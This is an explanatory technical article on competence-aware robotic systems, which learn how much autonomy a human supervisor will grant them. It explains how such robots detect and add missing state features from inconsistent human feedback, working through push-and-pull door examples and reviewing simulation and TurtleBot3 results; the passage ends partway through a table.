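# How a Robot Finds Features Missing from Its Model of Its Own Competence

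## How a robot learns its competence, and what happens when two situations look the same

Many robots work with a person who can step in when needed. A delivery robot may cross an empty courtyard alone, ask permission before crossing a street, and call for help at a door it cannot open. Designers can rarely specify in advance how much help a robot needs in each situation, so some robots learn this as they work, from the person's approvals, refusals and interventions.

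*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) describes a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors. Its model of the world records both kinds only as "closed door". The person in charge correctly approves every attempt on a push door and refuses every attempt on a pull door, but the robot groups all the answers together. If it meets both kinds equally often, it estimates a 50% chance of approval for any closed door, and more attempts only fix that estimate more firmly. In a building where four doors in five are push doors, the estimate would be 80%. The robot treats this number as a fact about the person, although it depends on the mix of doors in the building.

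### Planning for the robot and the person together

The robot in this example is a competence-aware system, a design from a group centered on the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the design. The system starts from an ordinary planning model, in which a state is a list of feature values. In the paper's driving simulation, the state of a car at an intersection consists of the intersection's number, the car's heading, the number of other vehicles, whether there are pedestrians, and whether something is blocking the view. The planner cannot use any information that isn't on the list. Designers still keep the list short because each new feature multiplies the number of states. Adding ten yes-or-no features makes 1,024 times as many states.

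For every state and action the model holds a cost and a set of probabilities for what happens next. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and its expected cost from state s is

V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where C is the cost of the next step, T gives the probability of landing in each state s′, and the sum covers everything still to come. The planner looks for the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.

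In a competence-aware system, the robot chooses both an action and a level of autonomy, which is a set of constraints on how it may carry out the action. The standard version has four levels and four feedback signals: approval, disapproval, override and no feedback. The costs below come from the driving simulation.

| Level | What happens | Possible signals | Cost to the person | Added cost of a negative signal |
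|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The person does the task | None | 10 | – |
| 1, verified | The robot asks first and acts only on approval | Approval, disapproval | 2 | 3 |
| 2, supervised | The robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over | Override, no feedback | 1 | 10 |
| 3, unsupervised | The robot acts alone | No feedback (the 2022 model also permits overrides) | 0 | – |

The robot does not know beforehand how the person will respond, so it estimates the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. It updates this estimate, called the feedback profile λ, after each response. The profile also depends on the level the robot has just been using, since someone who is already watching may react differently from someone who is not.

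The robot uses these estimates directly in planning. At level 1, the probability that the action goes ahead is the probability that the person approves it, and without approval the robot stays where it is. At level 2, if the person overrides the robot, they decide where it ends up. If the robot estimates the feedback wrongly, it therefore also predicts the outcome wrongly.

An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use in each state, and the robot must ask the person before adding another. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

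With these parts in place, competence has an exact definition. The competence of the system for action a in state s is the level l that minimizes expected cost given the person's true pattern of feedback, λᴴ:

χ(s, a) = argminₗ Q(s, (a, l); λᴴ).

Q is the expected total cost of taking the action at that level and then following the best plan. Level-optimality is the share of states in which the robot operates at its competence.

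When the robot's features are good enough, the learning works well, at least in simulation. Basich and colleagues gave a simulated campus robot the same delivery repeatedly. In the first episode, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and took 41.7% unsupervised. By episode 150, it had stopped asking for approval, took 87.5% of its actions alone and left the other 12.5% to the person. It was then close to 100% level-optimal in the states its route could reach, after about 275 feedback signals. Across all states, level-optimality stayed at about 90% because the robot no longer visited the states where it still had something to learn.

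### Competence as a property of the pair

In this model, "competence" covers what a person will permit the robot to do as well as the ordinary sense of what it can do, because it is defined using the person's feedback. The same robot can therefore have a lower competence with a nervous supervisor than with one who knows its abilities well. The highest level of autonomy a person permits is also not always the best. A driver who allows unsupervised driving but keeps grabbing the wheel may require more human effort than one who watches throughout.

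Basich and colleagues defend this choice on safety grounds. A person may know of dangers that the robot cannot sense, such as black ice on a sidewalk, and a robot that learns where people refuse can stay off the ice without knowing why. The choice also means they don't have to pick an arbitrary performance score above which a robot counts as competent. However, the robot inherits the person's mistakes. A nervous supervisor lowers its competence, and an overtrusting one would raise it. The model rules out overtrust by assuming that the person understands the robot well enough to stop anything it cannot do.

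A feature can also matter without changing the robot's task. Basich and colleagues imagine an autonomous car stuck behind a parked truck on a road with one lane in each direction, so it must use the oncoming lane to get past. It can wait, edge out for a better view, or go. If a car is coming the other way, waiting is the safe choice. Then another car pulls up behind and has to wait too. The autonomous car's driver feels pressured, overrides the safe decision to wait and takes the wheel.

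A designer would have had good reason to leave the trailing vehicle out of the planner, because including it adds states without changing any maneuver's safety or chance of success. Without it, though, the driver sometimes tolerates waiting and sometimes does not, in what looks like the same situation. The records look as random as those in the door problem, although the missing fact here is about the driver's patience rather than the robot's own abilities.

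There is a little evidence that real models have such gaps. Basich and colleagues collected overrides from two safety drivers in a prototype autonomous car and correlated three types of override with the eleven features in the car's model. Most of the correlations were weak, and the drivers differed. One feature had a correlation of −0.17 with one type of override for the first driver and −0.55 for the second. (They write that every coefficient is within ±0.4, but their table contradicts this for the second driver.) A missing feature would produce weak correlations, but so would a driver who is inconsistent or who weighs several features together. The correlations are therefore evidence that feedback is hard to predict, but they don't explain why.

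### Why convergence does not solve the problem

Basich and colleagues proved that a competence-aware system converges to level-optimality, meaning that it finds the best level for each state on its own list. They assumed that the person's feedback follows a fixed distribution, that the robot keeps trying every action in every state, and that the person permits a chain of levels leading from the starting level to the best one. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* that this result does not establish how good the resulting competence is. If a state lumps together situations that call for different levels, the best single level for that state may suit none of them.

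The costs in the table make this concrete. Carry them over to the doors, ignore the cost of the opening itself, and let half the doors be pull doors. A robot that could tell the doors apart would open push doors alone, for nothing, and hand pull doors to the person for 10. Its average cost is 5 per door. A robot that records only "closed door" has to treat them all alike:

- Handing over every door costs 10.
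- Asking first, and handing over after a refusal, costs 2 at a push door and 15 at a pull door, an average of 8.5.
- Acting under supervision costs 1 at a push door and 11 at a pull door, an average of 6.

Suppose the person, thinking of the pull doors, refuses to allow unsupervised opening. The robot then settles on supervision. It is now level-optimal for "closed door", but supervision is the wrong level for every door in the building, because the person has to watch the robot open push doors it could open alone and step in at pull doors after it tries and fails. If more than nine doors in ten were pull doors, the cost of supervision would exceed 10, and the robot would hand over every door, including the ones it can open.

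In a simulation of the parked-truck problem by Basich and colleagues, a car that could not add features similarly learned to rely on full human control in a large share of its states. That was right for some values of the missing features and wrong for others.

The robot can also mistakenly give itself too much autonomy. If it asks for permission to work unsupervised at a push door, the person may sensibly agree. But the robot records the permission for "closed door" and applies it at the next pull door too. Basich and colleagues prove that gated exploration never leads to a level of autonomy the person would refuse, but their proof assumes that the robot and the person divide the world into the same states.

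The model allows for human error. In the 2022 paper, a person's consistency, ε, is the probability of giving the correct signal for a situation (the 2020 papers used ε for the noise instead). If someone is right 95% of the time, the record for pull doors alone should show about 95% refusals. A record near 50% is far from what that person would produce in a single kind of situation, so the robot can use the gap as a sign that the record may mix more than one kind.

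### Perceptual aliasing and the idea of splitting states

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, had met the problem decades earlier. Whitehead and Ballard (1990), in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*, called it perceptual aliasing, which means that different situations in the world produce the same internal state. Chrisman, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot that sees only forward and has to decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

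Aliasing can make a learner's policy worse as well as blur its value estimates. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, analyzed a row of eight places with a reward at the far end, where the third and sixth places look identical to the learner. The learned value of the merged place falls between the two true values, so the third place looks better than it is. At the fourth place, going back then seems better than going on, so even a learner that starts with the correct policy drifts away from it.

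A competence-aware system has a milder version of this problem. Its estimate also falls between the true values, at one half when the truth is 0 or 1. But its designers supply the model of how its actions change the world, so the estimate can stabilize as long as the mix of doors the robot encounters stays the same.

*Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1994) groups the remedies for aliased states into three kinds. A learner can avoid the states, if there is a route around them. It can accept a compromise policy, which may be dangerous where a wrong action does harm. Or it can add detail to its description of the world until it can tell the states apart, which McCallum considered the most robust remedy. The robot that relies on human supervision or hands over control at every door is following a compromise policy.

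The refinement method for competence-aware systems descends from McCallum's work. A robot could keep adding distinctions to its description forever, so the hard part is knowing when to stop. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, proposed splitting a state only when the split helps to predict future reward. McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, combined statistical tests, which separate real structure from noise, with a faster way of learning from stored experiences.

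This line of work led to an algorithm called U-Tree, which McCallum tested on a simulated highway in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*. U-Tree begins with a single state that covers everything. It tries splitting the state by a sensed feature or by something remembered from a few steps earlier, then compares the future rewards on the two sides. It makes the split permanent if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, finds a difference. The driving task had over 21,000 world states and over 2,500 possible sensor readings. U-Tree ended up with 143 internal states and drove better than a policy that an expert had spent two hours writing.

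Avoiding needless splits matters because they can make a model much more complex. In *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2007) studied how to refine a coarse description just enough to predict what one cares about. In one example, an agent on a three-by-three grid has to predict only whether it will be in the right-hand column. Lumping the other two columns together fails, because a step east reaches the right-hand column from the middle column but not from the left. Telling the three columns apart is enough. Splitting the left column again does not improve the predictions, but it triples the model's complexity by their measure, from 3 to 9.

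More recent work has looked for better ways to detect hidden information. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes* (2024) compares two estimates of the same future reward, only one of which assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. The estimates are equal when that assumption holds, and they almost always differ for a broad class of problems with hidden information. Both this test and U-Tree's are based on reward. A competence-aware system has a different source of evidence, the person's feedback, which can vary with things that make no difference to the task itself, such as a queue of traffic.

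Researchers have tried four ways of dealing with features missing from the robot's model. Iterative state space refinement, from Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues, searches the features that the robot can already sense but its planner ignores. A second approach is to ask a person what the missing feature is. A third uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and can suggest a feature that nobody had listed. In the fourth, the robot learns to predict failure directly from raw sensor data, without naming a feature.

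## Choosing the missing feature from what the robot already senses

The delivery robot's camera may pick up a door's handle, size and color while the planner records only whether the door is open or closed. Iterative state space refinement searches such unused details for one that would make the person's answers predictable, and adds it to the planner. Basich and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) revised and named it, and Basich and colleagues revised it again in their 2022 account of competence-aware systems.

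The features the robot can sense, F, consist of active features, F̂, which the planner uses, and inactive features, F̆, which it ignores. If the person is reacting to something the robot cannot sense, such as black ice, the method can at best find a stand-in for it.

Much of the method's appeal is that the search uses approvals, refusals and overrides the robot has already stored, so it needs no extra work from the person. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, describes it as a way to exploit apparent inconsistencies in existing feedback.

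Refinement also keeps the planner small. The simulated car in the 2022 paper can sense six things that its planner doesn't use: whether there is a vehicle behind it, to its left or to its right, whether it has been waiting, whether it is day or night, and whether the weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. Adding all six would multiply the number of states by 96. For a passenger who worries only about bad weather and darkness, it is enough to add the weather and the time of day, which multiplies the number by 6.

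The designers could not pick those two features in advance, because another passenger may care about the car behind instead. The robot can find out which features matter only after meeting the person, so it has to search for them during deployment. It can add a feature without an engineer because doing so leaves most of the planning model unchanged.

### Finding a state to split

Suppose that the delivery robot has asked for approval at closed doors 40 times and has received 20 approvals and 20 disapprovals. The search begins with states like this one, where the robot cannot tell what the person will answer. Formally, a state s is indiscriminate if it has at least one action a for which every feedback signal σ satisfies

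λ(σ | s, a) ≤ 1 − δ.

Here λ is the feedback profile and 1 − δ is the confidence the designer requires. Basich and colleagues call δ the discrimination slack. With δ = 0.10, the most likely signal must have a probability above 0.90. At closed doors, approval and disapproval each have a probability of 0.50, so the state is indiscriminate.

The designer has to keep δ within a range:

1 − ε < δ < 1 − 1/|Σ|,

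where ε is the person's consistency and |Σ| is the number of possible signals. If δ were below the range, the robot would demand more confidence than the person's own error rate allows, and it would go on suspecting states that have nothing wrong with them. If δ were above the range, the robot would never suspect any state, because the likeliest of four signals always has a probability of at least one quarter. For four signals and a person who is right 95% of the time, δ must lie between 0.05 and 0.75. The 2020 paper writes the lower limit as ε, its symbol for the noise.

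Within this range, a smaller δ flags more states, which leads to more features and a larger planner, while a larger δ leaves more of the person's behavior unexplained. Basich and colleagues suggest that designers could set δ from expert knowledge or offline tests, or let the system tune δ as it works.

A state can also look unpredictable because the robot has rarely visited it. After one approval and one disapproval the estimate is 50%, but a person who is right 95% of the time would produce that record about one time in ten. To avoid this, Basich and colleagues at first required at least 30 visits to the state and action.

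In 2021 they replaced the fixed minimum with a probability test, which they kept in 2022. The robot supposes that one signal is the correct answer and works out how probable its stored record would be if the person gave that answer with probability ε. It does this for every signal and takes the highest result. If even that is below a threshold, pε, then no single correct answer explains the record well, and the state remains a suspect:

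max over σ of Pr(record | σ is correct) < pε.

For the closed door, suppose that approval is correct and that the person gives it 95% of the time. The probability of exactly 20 approvals and 20 disapprovals, in any order, is

C(40, 20) × 0.95²⁰ × 0.05²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶,

where C(40, 20) is the number of ways to arrange the answers. Supposing that disapproval is correct gives the same figure. Chance is therefore not a serious explanation for this record.

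In the text of both the 2021 and 2022 papers, the robot considers a state under this test only if the probability is *at least* pε, but the pseudocode requires it to be below pε. The pseudocode must be right, since the version in the text would select the records that a single answer explains best.

The probability test can detect a missing feature sooner than the 30-visit rule and raises fewer false alarms. If the person is right 95% of the time, three approvals and three disapprovals have a probability of only 0.2%, so the robot doesn't need to wait for another 24 visits. A record of 26 approvals and 4 disapprovals meets the 30-visit rule and falls short of 0.90 confidence, but it has a probability of 4.5% even when approval is always correct. A robot that checks hundreds of states would get many such records by chance. With pε at 1%, for example, it would ignore them.

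Neither rule can distinguish a missing feature from other causes of mixed answers, such as a person who changed their mind halfway through.

If several states are still suspect, the robot picks one at random to work on. Each run of the algorithm adds at most one discriminator, and the robot runs it again as more feedback comes in.

### Ranking the inactive features

A discriminator is any set D of inactive features that improves the feedback profile by at least a chosen margin, α, when the robot adds it to the active ones. In symbols,

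M(F̂ ∪ D) − M(F̂) ≥ α, with 0 < α < 1,

where M measures how well a profile built on those features predicts feedback.

D can contain several features because some matter only in combination. One of the simulated passengers in the 2022 paper takes over at intersections if it is both rainy and dark, so rain or darkness alone is a poor predictor. But twenty inactive features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Basich and colleagues therefore leave the size of the sets as a setting, and suggest that one could start with small sets and try larger ones until the search finds a discriminator.

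Testing a candidate feature properly requires training a new feedback profile, so the robot first ranks the candidates with a faster calculation. The 2020 version used the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship. The robot takes the training records for the suspect state and action and correlates each value of each inactive feature with each feedback signal. For each value it keeps the strongest correlation, whether positive or negative, because a feature that reliably goes with refusal is as useful as one that reliably goes with approval. It then averages these correlations over the feature's values to get a score. Basich and colleagues found that rank-order correlations did worse, since feedback signals have no natural order.

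Suppose that the robot has two inactive features to choose from, the door's type and its color. Of the 40 closed doors, 20 were push doors and 20 were pull doors, and 20 were blue and 20 red. The person approved 19 of the 20 attempts on push doors but only 1 of the 20 on pull doors. Sorted by color, the same answers give 14 approvals out of 20 for blue doors and 6 out of 20 for red. Because the groups are all the same size, each correlation is just the difference between two approval rates:

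- door type: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9
- color: 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4

Door type ranks first. Color has some predictive value only because the blue doors in this building are more often push doors than the red ones are. The figures fit a building where 14 of the 20 blue doors and 6 of the 20 red doors are push doors.

In 2021 Basich and colleagues switched to a standard method called maximum relevance, minimum redundancy, or mRMR. It builds up a set of features one at a time. At each step it looks for the feature that carries the most information about the outcome and repeats the least of what the chosen features already carry. Zhao, Anand and Wang (2019), in *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods*, give the score of a candidate X as

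I(Y, X) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Xₛ, X),

where Y is the outcome, S is the set of features chosen so far, and the sum runs over the features Xₛ in that set. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y, X) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

With logarithms to base 2, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries 1 bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Door type supplies 0.71 bits about whether the person will approve, and color supplies 0.12, so mRMR picks door type first. Color also carries 0.12 bits about door type, which mRMR subtracts as redundancy, so color's score drops to 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. Ranking by correlation alone would have kept color in second place, with 0.4.

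In the 2022 version the robot uses a faster variant called FCQ. It replaces mutual information with two simpler statistics and divides instead of subtracting:

F(Y, X) / [(1/|S|) Σ ρ(Xₛ, X)].

F is the F-statistic, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. F is about 162 for door type and 7 for door color.

Zhao and colleagues compared eight ways of selecting features for marketing models at Uber. On three real datasets, FCQ took between 11 and 31 seconds, while the mutual-information versions took between 12 and 46 minutes. On synthetic data, the features FCQ chose also led to slightly better predictions. Customer records are very different from data about door handles, but FCQ's speed is useful to a robot that runs the search while it is working.

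All of these scores measure the relevance of one feature at a time, which fits poorly with the reason for allowing D to be a set. A supervisor might, for example, stop the robot whenever its headlight is on by day or off at night. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the headlight nor the time of day correlates with the supervisor's answers, although the two together determine every answer. Both features would therefore rank at the bottom, and a search would find the pair only if it scored pairs as units or tried them regardless of rank.

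### Testing the best candidates

In the 2020 and 2021 experiments, the robot ranks candidates using three quarters of the stored feedback and keeps the rest for validation. It temporarily adds each candidate near the top of the ranking to the active features separately and trains a new feedback profile on the data used for ranking. It then compares the profiles on the validation records. In the 2020 experiments, however, the robot trained a profile for only the top-ranked candidate, so a test on new records could reject a bad choice but not replace it with the runner-up.

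The form of the profile matters because it limits which patterns the robot can recognize. The first two versions use a GA²M, an additive model with pairwise interactions. It gives every feature its own contribution to the prediction, adds a contribution for every pair of features, and sums them:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

A person can inspect each contribution separately, which Basich and colleagues considered an advantage for robots. But the model has no term for three features acting together. In the 2022 paper, the cautious simulated driver refuses to let the car overtake on a two-lane road when it is raining at night. By then Basich and colleagues had switched to random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and can represent a rule like this directly.

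To compare the profiles, the 2021 and 2022 versions use the Matthews correlation coefficient. For two possible answers it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN count the correct predictions of "yes" and "no", and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a random one about 0. This is a more demanding measure than accuracy when one answer dominates. If the person leaves the robot alone 95% of the time, a profile that always predicts "no override" is 95% accurate, but it has learned nothing and its coefficient is conventionally 0.

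The three versions used these settings:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against chance | At least 30 visits | Probability test | Probability test |
| Ranking | Pearson correlation | mRMR | mRMR, FCQ variant |
| Feedback profile | Additive model with pairs | Additive model with pairs | Random forest |
| Reported δ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Not reported |
| Rule for adding a feature | Better than the current profile by a margin α | Matthews coefficient above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than before | Matthews coefficient positive and at least 0.2 higher than before |

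We can apply the different validation rules to the door data, using all 40 records instead of a held-back quarter for simplicity. The old profile gives the same prediction at every closed door, so its coefficient is 0. Adding door type raises the coefficient to 0.9, which passes both the 2021 and the 2022 rule.

Now suppose the robot cannot sense door type, so color is the only candidate. Color brings the coefficient to 0.4. The robot would reject color under the 2021 rule, because 0.4 is below 0.5, but under the 2022 rule it would accept color and add a feature that the person doesn't care about.

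The 2022 rule can also reject the right feature. Suppose the 40 closed-door records are part of a set of 400, and the profile already correctly predicts 95% of the other 360, with approvals and disapprovals equally common. Adding door type then raises the overall coefficient from 0.81 to 0.90. That increase is enough for the 2021 rule but less than half of what the 2022 rule requires. When Basich and colleagues chose the smaller margin, they warned that stricter requirements could miss features that affect only a small part of the state space, in the extreme case a single state.

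### The two new states

Once door type has passed, the robot replaces "closed door" with "closed push door" and "closed pull door". It needs no new data to estimate the feedback in these states, because it can sort the 40 answers it already has. With δ = 0.10, a state needs one signal with a probability above 0.90:

| State | Approvals | Disapprovals | Probability of the likeliest signal | Indiscriminate? |
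|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed door | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Closed push door | 19 | 1 | 0.95 (approval) | No |
| Closed pull door | 1 | 19 | 0.95 (disapproval) | No |
| Closed blue door, if the robot had chosen color | 14 | 6 | 0.70 (approval) | Yes |
| Closed red door, if the robot had chosen color | 6 | 14 | 0.70 (disapproval) | Yes |

Splitting the unpredictable state by type resolves the unpredictability. If the robot had split it by color instead, it would have had two unpredictable states and would have had to search again.

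This example uses δ = 0.10 instead of the 0.95 given in both the 2020 and 2021 papers, because 0.95 is outside the papers' own permitted range. With four signals, δ must be below 0.75. A δ of 0.95 would set the required confidence at 0.05, and the most likely of four signals always has a higher probability than that, so the robot would never have flagged a state. It did flag states and add features in the experiments, so 0.95 is probably the required confidence, 1 − δ, and the true δ is 0.05.

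Even 0.05 is at the edge of the range for a person with 95% consistency. It can work because the simulation picks a signal at random in 5% of cases, and a random pick is sometimes correct. With two possible answers, the simulated person is right 97.5% of the time.

A threshold this high still produces false alarms. If the profile follows the recorded frequencies, two wrong answers in 30 visits bring the most likely signal down to 93%. A person who is right 97.5% of the time makes at least two mistakes in 30 visits about one time in six. The later steps have to catch these cases.

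A split can also uncover a problem the robot had not noticed. Suppose a state has 91 approvals and 9 disapprovals, which is just good enough for δ = 0.10. The robot then adds a feature because of a problem in another state, and the feature also splits this state into one part with 80 approvals and another with 11 approvals and 9 disapprovals. The smaller part is indiscriminate. Basich and colleagues remark that adding a discriminator never makes a good state indiscriminate, but they count the original state as no longer existing once it has split. They do prove that the robot eventually runs out of indiscriminate states if it can sense every feature the person uses and keeps trying every action in every state.

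Such side effects can occur because the robot chooses a feature for one state but adds it to the whole model. Door type is harmless because it applies only to doors, but time of day applies everywhere, so adding it multiplies the number of states across the map, including in places where the person's answers were already predictable. McCallum's U-Tree instead splits only the internal state that needs the extra distinction.

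### What the update changes

After adding the feature, the robot uses the stored records to recalculate the feedback profile (λ) and its model of what happens after the person takes over (τᴴ). It then makes a new plan. It does not change its transition model (T), which predicts what its own actions do, or its cost model (C).

The plan can still change a great deal, because the robot combines these parts when it predicts an outcome. Under supervision, the probability of ending up in state s′ is

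λ(no feedback) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τᴴ(s, a, s′).

Before the split, the robot expects the person to step in at half of all closed doors. After the split, it expects this at 5% of push doors and 95% of pull doors, assuming the person overrides at the same rate as they refuse.

With the costs from the driving simulation, supervision had an expected cost of 6 at any closed door. It now has an expected cost of 1.5 at a push door and 10.5 at a pull door. Handing over has a cost of 10, so it is now slightly better than supervision at pull doors. If the robot hands over there, the average expected cost for an equal mix of doors falls only from 6 to 5.75.

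Most of the benefit comes from the robot now being able to request permission to open only push doors. In the 2022 navigation test, the simulated person allows unsupervised operation if the probability of an override is below 15%. This person would refuse the request for "closed door", where the probability is 50%, and grant it for "closed push door", where it is 5%. The average cost then falls to 5, the same as for a robot whose model distinguished push and pull doors from the start. The search requires no input from the person, but the robot may need to make another request to use the result fully.

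The pseudocode doesn't specify which permissions the new states start with. If both inherited the permissions for "closed door", a permission meant only for push doors would still cover pull doors. Starting both from a cautious setting would be safer but lead to more requests.

Leaving T alone is reasonable only under two assumptions: T is accurate enough wherever the person lets the robot act autonomously, and the person gives consistent feedback and understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting things it cannot do. Errors in T then do no harm. For example, the robot's model may wrongly predict that it can open a pull door, but the person will not let it try, so the plan doesn't depend on that prediction.

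Basich and colleagues defend the assumption about T by limiting the method to systems whose designers could not foresee every situation but modeled the ones they did foresee well. They also argue that training and standard criteria for feedback can improve people's understanding, and that detecting and recovering from failures are separate research problems. In the dissertation, Basich extends the underlying system from one person to several operators whose condition varies.

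The assumption about T could fail without anyone noticing. For example, the robot might slip a little on wet floors, but not badly enough for the person to forbid it from crossing them. A few overrides might lead it to add "wet floor" as a feature. It would then expect more overrides on wet floors, but its model would still predict a normal crossing whenever nobody stepped in. Basich and colleagues suggest that the method could still identify the missing feature here, and that a software update could then correct the transition and cost models. This would lose the advantage of making the whole change automatically.

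Another difficulty arises when the added feature changes over time. Whether a door must be pushed doesn't change, so the robot can record this on its map and plan around it. A car may be behind the robot's car at one intersection and gone by the next. To plan a route properly, the robot would need to know how likely each change is, but its original transition model doesn't include trailing vehicles.

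In the 2022 navigation test, the added features could change at every new state, and Basich and colleagues deliberately left these changes out of the planner. The simulated car could learn that its passenger takes over when a vehicle is waiting behind, and adjust its level of autonomy when it sensed one there. But it could not predict where on its route this was likely to happen.

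## Tests of refinement in simulation and on a small robot

In 2020 Basich and colleagues tested refinement on a simulated robot that has to open doors and cross streets to deliver packages around a college campus. The doors are light, medium or heavy, come in various colors, and open with a push or a pull. Traffic at each crosswalk changes between visits, but the visibility and the type of street (one-way or two-way) stay the same. The robot's planner starts out considering only whether a door is open or closed and how heavy the traffic is. The simulated person also considers the door's size, the way it opens, and the visibility at the crosswalk.

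Basich and colleagues included the remaining two features, door color and street type, as decoys that have no effect on the person's answers. In one building, door color matches door size perfectly, and street type matches visibility with a single exception. A robot that accepted any feature correlated with the person's answers could easily have picked one of these.

The simulated person is a program that follows fixed rules, except that it picks a signal at random 5% of the time. This is artificial, but it makes level-optimality easy to measure. The researchers wrote the rules, so they can work out the right level for every state, whereas they could only estimate it for a real person.

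In one experiment, the robot got a new random delivery in every episode. Its level-optimality, averaged over 10 trials, rose to nearly 100%, both across all states and across the states it had visited. The score climbed after each new feature and then leveled off until the next one. The robot added the features that the person used and neither of the decoys. A robot that could not add features gained only a few percentage points across all states.

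Refinement also made the robot's expected cost almost identical to the cost it incurred, while the robot without refinement kept incurring much higher costs than it expected. This is a useful second check because the cost estimate depends on the predicted feedback.

In the other experiment, the robot made the same delivery every time. It never added visibility, because its route included only one crosswalk. Visibility there was the same in every record, so it could not help predict anything. The omission probably did little harm on this route, since the planner already included traffic, the only thing that varied at the crosswalk. It could cause trouble if someone later sent the robot across a street with a blind corner. Refinement still made a large difference. Without it, the robot stayed below 40% level-optimality on the states it visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the robot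 that had it, and had used over 100 more feedback signals by the same point.

### A baseline that starts at 93%

In 2021, Basich and colleagues tested the revised algorithm on the same campus with a person who was harder to predict. This person also considered the number of pedestrians, which the robot could not sense. The robot did know the time of day, which affected how many pedestrians there were. Over 200 random deliveries, each simulated 10 times, the robot added four features: door size, the way the door opens, visibility, and the time of day as a stand-in for pedestrian traffic.

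The refining robot's level-optimality across all states reached roughly 100%, while the robot without refinement stayed at about 93%, where it had started before learning anything. The gain looks small because most places on the campus have no door or crosswalk, and the robot already has permission to move around alone there, which is the right level.

Suppose the map has 1,000 states, and the robot has something to learn in only 70 of them. A robot that chooses the wrong level in all 70 still scores 93%. If refinement corrects all 70 mistakes, the score rises by only 7 points, even though the robot now chooses correctly in every state where it had something to learn. Basich and colleagues don't give a separate score for doors and crosswalks, which would have shown the effect directly.

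A large number of easy states can also hide the refined robot's remaining mistakes. Its score on the states it visited was lower, at over 90%. If it had visited 100 of the 1,000 states and chosen the wrong level in 8 of them, it would have scored 92% on visited states and 99.2% overall.

The other measurements don't have this problem. By the 200th delivery, the refined robot rarely needed new feedback, and its running total of signals had begun to flatten, while the other robot's was still growing at a constant rate. The refined robot's error in predicting its costs fell close to zero, while the other's remained large throughout.

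### Three paths on a TurtleBot3

Basich and colleagues also ran the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. It had to get from one corner of a map to another, and the person would let it open push doors along the way but not pull doors.

At first the robot's model did not distinguish between types of door, so the robot took the shortest path, which led to a pull door, and had to ask for help. It then added door type to its model and chose a path through a push door, but the next door on that path was a pull door. The robot tried to open it because it could not yet tell whether the person objected to all pull doors or only to the first one. After the person refused a second time, the robot asked for help again. From then on it took a longer path that used only push doors.

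The middle path is the most informative part of the trial because it shows that refinement can find the right feature some time before the robot can make full use of it. In the earlier example of 40 closed doors, the robot could sort its stored answers by door type and immediately had a good estimate for each type, but the TurtleBot3 had too few answers to be confident about the new feature. Its model also includes location, so one refusal at one pull door fits "no pull doors" and "not this door" equally well.

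The trial shows that a physical robot can go from feedback to a new feature to a new plan. It doesn't show how reliably, because Basich and colleagues describe only a single sequence of paths. They don't report how many runs or feedback signals there were, and they describe no comparison robot.

### Simulated driving

In 2022 Basich and colleagues tested refinement in two driving simulations. In one, a car plans routes on a map based on the area around Amherst, Massachusetts. In the other, the car has to use the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle, as in the parked-truck problem described earlier.

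In the first tests, no features were missing from the car's planner. The navigation test used four simulated people. Three gave the correct signal 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, and the fourth started at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points with each trip. With each of them, the car achieved 100% level-optimality on all the states it could reach, although the 80% person had to give roughly twice as many signals. The car also changed its routes and tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, which have many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads.

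Noise in the feedback therefore slowed learning without preventing it. It might prevent it when features are missing, because noise makes a missing feature harder to detect and identify. None of the refinement experiments tested this. Both campus studies used 5% noise, and the driving tests used a fixed amount that Basich and colleagues don't report.

For the refinement tests, they gave the simulated people additional reasons to intervene, based on things that the car can sense but its planner ignores. "Cautious" worries about driving conditions, "Conscientious" doesn't want to hold up other drivers, and "Rushed", who appears only in the obstacle test, hates waiting. Each of them intervenes in the following situations:

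| Person | Navigation | Passing an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Overtaking on a single-lane road; turning right with a blocked view, a pedestrian and another vehicle; other maneuvers at intersections with slightly less going on | Stopping in the oncoming lane or when the road is visibly clear; edging forward when the view is already good; going without a view, or into oncoming traffic without priority |
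| Cautious | Any action in snow at night; overtaking in snow, or on a two-lane road in rain at night; any intersection in rain at night | Any action in snow, or in rain at night |
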